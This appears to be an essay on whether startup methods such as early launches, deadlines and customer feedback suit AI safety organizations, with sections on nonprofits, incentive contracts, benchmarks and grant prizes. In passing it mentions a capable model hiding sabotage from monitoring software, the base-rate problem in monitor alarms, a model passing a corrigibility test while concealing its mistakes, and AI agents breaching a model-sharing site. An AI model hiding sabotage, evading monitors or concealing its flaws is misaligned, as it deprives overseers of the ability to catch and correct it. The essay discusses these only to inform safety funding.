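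Fifty Years could find out more by following everyone in its AI safety group, including those who gave up. It could record at the start what each founder had done before and how much money they had, then note when each first showed a product to a user who wasn't a friend or funder.

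## What the cases share, and where research organizations do not fit

Coordinal and Goodfire are only two companies, but nearly every program that safety founders have borrowed from shares a few habits. One is to run a small test before making a large commitment. I-Corps teams interview customers before they start a company, Flagship tries to refute an idea before it hires a chief executive, and Charity Entrepreneurship spends 20 minutes on an idea before it spends 80 hours.

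Deadlines are almost as common. Y Combinator has Demo Day, GovAI's residents get 12 months, and a focused research organization closes or finds a new home after about five years. Several programs also make it easier to stop. Flagship's scientists can move to another project, and GovAI accepts a considered decision not to launch. The methods may help most with stopping, since both the accelerator companies in Yu's study and the scientifically trained founders in the European trials gave up weak projects sooner.

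Fewer of the cases use co-founder trials. Charity Entrepreneurship and Catalyze have strangers work together before they commit, while Y Combinator mostly takes existing teams. Mehta went through three partnerships in about 15 months at Coordinal, which shows how disruptive a bad match can be. The first of those partnerships began at Catalyze, however, so a trial does not guarantee a lasting match.

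The programs differ most in who or what judges the result. Customers judge a Y Combinator company, and clinical trials in patients eventually show whether a Flagship drug works. Charity Entrepreneurship relies heavily on cost-effectiveness estimates. At Project Tailwind, the funder decides. A cheap test or a deadline is useful only if someone can tell what the result means, and for some research organizations it is unclear who could.

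### Four premises behind startup methods

Advocates of startup methods tell founders to launch early, follow their users and expect most projects to fail. The argument behind this advice has four premises:

1. Someone outside the organization can soon tell whether its output is good, and acts on that judgment.
2. That person's benefit is what the organization exists for.
3. A failure costs only the money invested.
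4. Backers can recognize the winners, and the winners pay for the losers.

A chain of bakeries meets all four conditions. Customers taste the bread the same day and decide whether to come back. Pleasing them is the purpose of the business. If a branch fails, the owners lose their money, and profits from the busy branches cover the loss.

Each premise supports a different part of the advice. If outsiders can't judge the work quickly, a founder learns nothing from launching early. If users want something other than what the organization exists to provide, following their wishes leads it away from its purpose. Tolerating failure is much less attractive when the failures harm outsiders. And a backer who can't tell which organizations succeeded doesn't learn whom to back next time.

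The first example is a company that sells software for monitoring coding agents. Its customers find out within weeks whether the software stops an agent from deleting files, and they renew or cancel accordingly. It is harder for them to find out whether the software would catch a capable model that hides its sabotage, because they may never encounter one during the contract. Customers are therefore good judges of the product's everyday performance but poor judges of the part that matters most for severe risks. Investors can easily tell which companies are succeeding, but only by their sales.

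An evaluator such as METR has a harder time. An AI company can tell whether a report contained anything new, and a government institute can tell whether it answered the question, but neither can easily tell what the evaluator missed. The company benefits from a thorough test but also from passing quickly, and the people a bad release would harm have no part in the contract. Sometimes a donor pays on their behalf. Redwood Research investigated a breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents. Stan reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant. A nonprofit with that much donor money can more easily publish findings that an AI company dislikes.

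An experimental alignment group might train models to be less deceptive and measure the result. Other researchers can repeat the experiment within weeks to check whether the method works on today's models, but it may take years to learn whether it will work on much more capable ones. AI companies also may not act on the results, even if the paper is convincing.

Conceptual research gets the least help from outsiders. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) calls an AI system's goal corrigible if it creates no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to the goal. Mathematicians can check whether the conclusions follow from the definitions, but it is much harder to check whether anyone could train a future system to have such a goal. Readers may also admire the paper mainly because the problem is interesting.

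| Organization | Quick outside judgment that leads to action | The judge's benefit is the purpose | Failure costs only money | Winners are recognizable and pay for losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller of safety software | Yes for everyday faults, no for rare sabotage | Partly | Mostly, unless customers trust it too much | Yes, but sales pick the winners |
| Evaluator serving labs and governments | Partly; clients see what a test found but not what it missed | Partly; governments come closer than AI companies | No; a wrong pass can harm the public | Partly; good ones become known, but fees from a few clients are limited |
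| Experimental alignment group | Yes for results on today's models; companies may not act | Partly | Not always; its methods may speed up AI | Sometimes recognizable after years, but they bring in little money |
| Conceptual research group | Only for errors of logic | Unclear | Mostly, apart from researchers' time and false reassurance | No |

None of the four meets every premise, though the software company comes closest. How well an organization fits the premises does not show how important its work is. Founders who used this table to choose their work would all sell software, even though a conceptual group that found a solution could matter more than any product.

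The last column is a problem even for funders who accept it. *Our grantmaking process*, a page by an AI safety fund, compares its approach to that of a venture capital firm that backs many startups and hopes to profit from a few. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, Max Harms, who manages a small fund for alignment research, gives the same reason for rejecting merely decent proposals and uses Facebook as his example of a rare success. Looking for rare successes makes sense, but a grantmaker earns nothing from them and may never learn which grants they were.

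Without shares, funders also have a reason to wait for each other. Lightcone Commons, a platform that helps donors fund grants jointly, points out that investors want to be first because early money buys the most equity, while charitable funders would rather be last. If others pay for a project, a funder can keep its money for projects nobody else would support. Lightcone divides the cost in proportion to what each funder gives in that round. If one funder is giving $3 million and another $1 million, and both want a $400,000 project, they pay $300,000 and $100,000. This addresses fairness among the funders but not which projects deserve the money.

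### Why nonprofits arise when buyers can't judge quality

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained in 1980 why nonprofits do some work that companies could do. Someone who pays an organization to deliver food to people in a distant country never meets those people, so a company could deliver half of the food and keep the rest of the money for its owners. Hansmann called this problem contract failure. A nonprofit could cheat too, but it isn't allowed to distribute profits, so its managers have less to gain. A buyer who can't check the work may therefore prefer a nonprofit.

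Donors to AI safety research are in a similar position because they pay for protection that would mostly go to other people, and they can't easily check whether their money bought it. On Hansmann's account, the nonprofit form is a sensible response to this difficulty, so founders who choose it have not necessarily failed to find a business model.

*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that the theory fits only donors, though it treats donors and customers as if they had the same problem. This matters for an evaluator that has both. An AI company that buys a test can at least see whether the report was useful. A donor who pays for the same test wants to know that it was strict, and the nonprofit form does more to reassure the donor.

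*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further and finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It argues that theorists have wrongly compared what nonprofit and for-profit managers would personally gain from cheating. Nonprofit managers can have selfish motives too. They may want higher salaries or a larger staff, or they may want the organization to survive, as the managers in the cancer drug study seem to have wanted.

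Even if Hansmann was entirely right, a ban on distributing profits would solve only part of the problem. It makes deceiving donors less tempting, but most founders of safety nonprofits are sincere. A sincere researcher with a mistaken idea needs information, which the legal form doesn't provide.

### Why rewarding what is measurable can backfire

A funder could try to solve this by paying for something measurable. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why this can be worse than offering no reward. They discuss a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

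Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled a worker who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Stronger rewards for the measured tasks draw more attention away from the others. They found that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure one task well and the worker responds strongly to money.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, divided between running experiments and checking whether they mean anything, and the value of the work equals the hours spent on one task times the hours spent on the other. On a fixed salary, a researcher who doesn't mind how the hours are split can agree to the funder's preferred 20 and 20, which is worth 400. If the funder adds even a small bonus for each experiment, a researcher who cares only about pay will spend all 40 hours on experiments, and the work will be worth nothing (40 × 0). Real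 researchers also care about the truth, but even a split of 35 and 5 would reduce the value to 175.

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend splitting jobs so that one worker has the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another has the rest, with weaker ones. An AI safety organization could hold its software team to release dates and pay its theorists a fixed salary.

They also conclude that employers should restrict outside work most severely when the main job is hard to measure. This is a problem for research nonprofits that hope to support themselves with some consulting. Consulting income is much easier to measure than research insights, so consulting will tend to crowd out the research unless different people do each.

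In the model, the employer knows what good work would be worth but can't observe how much of it the worker does. A funder of conceptual alignment research often doesn't know what a good result would look like. A fixed salary removes a harmful incentive, but the funder still has to decide whom to pay and for how long.

### Use by AI companies

Funders who can't rely on sales have tried several other kinds of evidence. An AI company's use of a tool is the closest to a sale, because the company's engineers have to spend time on the tool and will probably abandon it if it doesn't work.

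*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* applied this idea to 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking money on July 31, 2026. For Transluce, which makes tools for examining AI systems, the outcome to forecast was whether a leading AI company or government institute would document its use of the tools in an official model evaluation. Passing citations and social media attention did not count. The exercise considered giving each proposal none, part or all of the money it sought. If forecasters put the chance of success at 30% without a donation and 40% with one, the donation's estimated counterfactual impact is ten percentage points. Sales figures don't provide such an estimate.

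FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* reports that many AI companies and institutes use Transluce's tools privately, but in public they prefer to name evaluation partners, such as METR or Apollo, over the makers of the tools behind an analysis. A donor who counted only mentions in official documents would therefore undervalue Transluce.

The method also leaves out some projects. The forecasting exercise excluded proposals that didn't suit its chosen kind of outcome. Its examples of projects it couldn't capture well were Mox, a community resource, and Doom Debates, which tries to raise awareness of AI risk. The method would also be a poor way to judge a group doing conceptual research, since a correct theory about systems that don't exist yet may have no users. Neither sales nor use by AI companies shows that a tool reduces severe risks.

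### Replication and benchmark scores

If a second team repeats an experiment and gets the same result, the first team probably didn't make it up or make a simple programming error. Replication, which AI has made cheaper, could have caught the faulty test at Laronde. But a result that is easy to repeat may still be unimportant.

Harms encountered this in 2026 while reviewing applications to the Corrigibility Research Fund. After a first reading, Harms gave each application to Claude for a separate assessment. Claude sometimes downloaded and ran applicants' published code, and gave them credit when their technical claims turned out to be true. Harms was worried about applicants who hid a superficial understanding of the subject, not about false technical claims. An applicant with a superficial understanding could easily have working code.

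Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, let outsiders compare systems and notice when one improves, but the improvement may have no practical use. Coordinal nearly tripled its score on METR's research tasks in a month, while a new user still couldn't operate its app.

A benchmark can also reduce a broad goal to a narrow one. Many applicants to Harms's fund proposed testing whether current models would resist correction. Harms thought this was easy to show and not very interesting, because corrigibility is a general disposition that includes volunteering information about one's own flaws. A model could score 100% on such a test by shutting down whenever asked and still conceal its mistakes.

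Another common problem is that the benchmark contains far more of the bad behavior than real life does. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of sabotage and wrongly flags 1% of honest actions. If half the actions in the benchmark are sabotage, about 99% of the monitor's alarms are correct. But if a company's AI agents take a million actions a week and ten are sabotage, the same monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms to catch nine or ten real cases, and the staff would probably stop reading the alarms.

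### Expert panels

Large funding programs usually have experts review proposals, because experts can consider whether a question is worth asking, which no score measures. Reviewers for the AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and philanthropies set up in 2023, chose from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Competition can be much fiercer, as in the British government's Alignment Project, which received more than 800 applications for its first round and funded 60, according to Griffin (2026) in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*. The funded projects covered mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, so the program was open to ideas from outside the usual field.

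One weakness comes from averaging reviewers' scores. Suppose five reviewers score proposals out of 10. Two give an unusual idea a 10 and the other three give it a 3, so it averages 5.8 and loses to a sound but unexciting proposal that gets a 6 from everyone. A funder who hopes for rare successes would often do better to pick the idea that two good reviewers love.

Who pays for the panel can matter too. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the Alignment Project's backers, with $7.5 million from OpenAI. There is no sign that these companies influenced which projects were funded, and companies that help pay for research may be more likely to use it. But a panel would find it awkward to fund a group whose main aim was to show that its backers' plans can't work.

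Experts may also disagree about the value of research long after it is finished. In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (May 2026), Braun thanked people who had taken on ambitious safety problems without success, and complained that jobs and funding discourage such ambition. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that ARC, a group known for theoretical work, had been a good bet. But he thought mechanistic interpretability, one of the field's largest research programs and the basis of Goodfire's business, had probably been bad for AI safety because its researchers could have done more useful things. If well-informed people can't agree on whether that research was worthwhile, a panel's verdict on a new idea will depend heavily on its members.

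### Funders' own judgment

A single funder can decide quickly and back an idea that most experts dislike, but its blind spots may affect everyone who applies. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants, so applicants have few other funders to turn to.

In *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, Harms describes this judgment frankly. More than 100 applicants asked for about $2.5 million in total, and eight of them received $132,000. Harms thought that an applicant's past work was often better evidence than the proposal, since a proposal is easier to fake. This favors people who are already well known, which Harms regretted, thinking it was probably often more valuable to support juniors and outsiders. Publishing detailed opinions also showed applicants what to write, and some apparently had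 an AI agent write it for them.

Comparing Harms's ratings with Claude's gives some idea of how reliable one reader is. The two independently gave the same rating to 73% of the 93 applications they both assessed. Rating every application "not promising" would have matched Harms slightly more often, because Harms initially dismissed about three quarters of all applications. In about one case in eight, Harms disagreed with Claude at first but accepted its rating after a closer look. A second reading can evidently change a fair number of decisions, though nobody knows which ratings were right.

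Some funders judge their early grants by whether the recipients later attract other funding. In 2023, people authorized to award grants on Manifund's behalf gave Apollo Research $335,000. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) estimates that Apollo raised about $20 million from investors in 2026 after becoming a company, and treats this as a roughly tenfold return in impact. The investment shows that Apollo survived and that investors expect it to make money, but not how much it reduced risk. Apollo had also received $2 million from other funders before the Manifund grants, so it might have reached the same point without them. The article also mentions that Apollo has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, which is better evidence of its effect on safety.

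### Later evaluation and retroactive payment

A project is usually easier to judge after a few years. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* reports on projects funded through the blog Astral Codex Ten. One team had developed a method for analyzing complex medical trials and made it about ten million times more efficient. After GPT-4 came out, the team switched to AI safety, worked on adversarial attacks and interpretability, and contributed to interpretability research at Anthropic. A milestone about medical trials would not have measured this later work. But the team reported its own achievements, and it is hard to tell how much the original grant contributed to them.

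A funder can also pay for research after it is finished, called retroactive funding. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised at least $200,000 for the year, about half of it as prizes for completed work. Researchers don't have to apply, and the funder can judge results rather than proposals.

The fund awarded $27,000 in prizes in July and another $48,000 in September, to about two dozen researchers. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) gave Hudson $14,000 for perhaps the clearest advance, but said that none of the past year's publications was a huge leap. Harms also warned readers not to take the exact sums too seriously, because they were one person's opinion. So the judge of a prize decides much as an ordinary grantmaker does, except that the judge can read the paper. The decision comes months after the research, but long before anyone can know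 whether the idea helps with more capable AI.

In principle, prizes could again let investors cover their losses on failed projects with gains from successful ones. An investor would support a researcher in return for a share of any later prize, and the fund hopes to encourage such partnerships. But the prizes would have to be much larger. The median applicant to the fund asked for $25,000. If a project of that size has a 10% chance of winning, an investor needs a $250,000 prize to break even, which is more than the fund's promised minimum for all of 2026. The fund admits that its long-term future is not guaranteed. If the investor also sees only an even chance that it will still exist when the work is done, the prize has to be $500,000.

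Prizes are easier to award for events than for ideas. *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026) describes prizes of $5 million to $20 million for independent organizations that get leading AI companies to help inspect each other's safety before a release. The investor Jaan Tallinn is putting up at least $5 million. An expert auditor would lead each inspection, and a rival company would contribute staff and computing power as the auditor's contractor. The judges can easily verify that an inspection took place, but they would again need expert judgment to decide whether it was thorough enough to find a hidden danger.

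### Harms beyond lost money

All of these substitutes detect benefits better than harms. The problem is clearest with retroactive payment, because a prize can't fall below zero. Suppose two projects each have a 10% chance of winning $250,000, and one also has a 20% chance of making dangerous AI easier to build. An investor would expect the same return from both, and so would have no financial reason to prefer the safer one.

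Safety organizations can do harm by making people feel safer than they are. Suppose an AI company's manual review catches eight out of ten dangerous models. A startup offers a cheap automated test that catches six, and the AI company drops the manual review to save money. Two more dangerous models out of every ten now get through, but the startup has succeeded by the usual startup measures, because its customer is pleased, its sales grow and its investors make a profit.

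Research can have the same effect without a product. A proof that a training method is safe may rest on an assumption that real systems violate, and a company that wants to release a model may not examine that assumption closely. The Corrigibility Research Fund says it is less likely to support work that is too optimistic about corrigibility, because such work could create a false sense of security.

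The fund also refuses work that it expects to speed up AI capabilities noticeably. Harms is even reluctant to support research that Anthropic would be eager to hire someone to do. Strong demand from a customer, which would encourage a startup, is here a reason for caution. According to Harms, another alignment researcher roughly disagrees and would not reject research just because it also advances capabilities, since that standard would rule out nearly all good alignment work. A sensible funder would weigh how much each project improves safety against how much it speeds up capabilities. Neither sales nor citations help with that comparison, because both tend to rise with either kind of progress.

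Harms points out that research could turn out badly even if the researchers solve the problem they set out to solve. An AI system that reliably accepts correction would be very useful to a dictatorship, and the harm would come from whoever used it.

An organization can also waste talented people's time, which was Shlegeris's complaint about interpretability. If it keeps scarce researchers on a weak idea for three years, a donor can replace the money it spent but not the time those researchers could have spent on better work.

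### Do startups and scientists manage without early feedback?

Defenders of startup methods could reply that other fields have these problems too. Moderna needed ten years to get its first vaccine authorized. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries before anyone used them to encrypt messages. If investors and universities had insisted on quick feedback, they would have missed both.

The reply is right that valuable work can go for years without a customer, but a long wait is different from having no final test. Drug companies have taken thousands of drugs through clinical trials, so they know roughly how often a drug that looks promising in a small trial succeeds in a large one, and they can use that record to decide how much weight to give a new early result. An investor in a slow startup also eventually learns whether it succeeded, and one who keeps choosing badly runs out of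 money. Nobody has a record like the drug companies' showing how often alignment methods that work on today's models also work on systems far more capable than people.

Basic science is a closer comparison, especially for conceptual groups, but it doesn't support using startup methods, because it mostly flourished without them. Universities gave scientists salaries, job security and colleagues who criticized their work, and didn't set weekly growth targets. Scientists could also be wrong for a long time without doing much harm. If a theory about prime numbers is mistaken, another mathematician can correct it 50 years later. AI safety researchers may have only a few years, and some mistakes about very powerful systems might be impossible to correct.

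How much this difference matters depends largely on how AI develops. If each generation of models is only somewhat more capable than the last, researchers can keep testing older methods on newer models. A method that still worked after three generations would have a short track record, and experimental alignment would start to resemble drug development. The reply would then be fairly convincing for experimental groups. But if the most dangerous behavior appears only once a model is capable enough to hide it, a record from earlier generations could mislead people just when they relied on it. Funders can start collecting evidence before this is settled. Each time a new generation of models comes out, they could pay an outside team to retest the methods they funded earlier and publish which ones still work.
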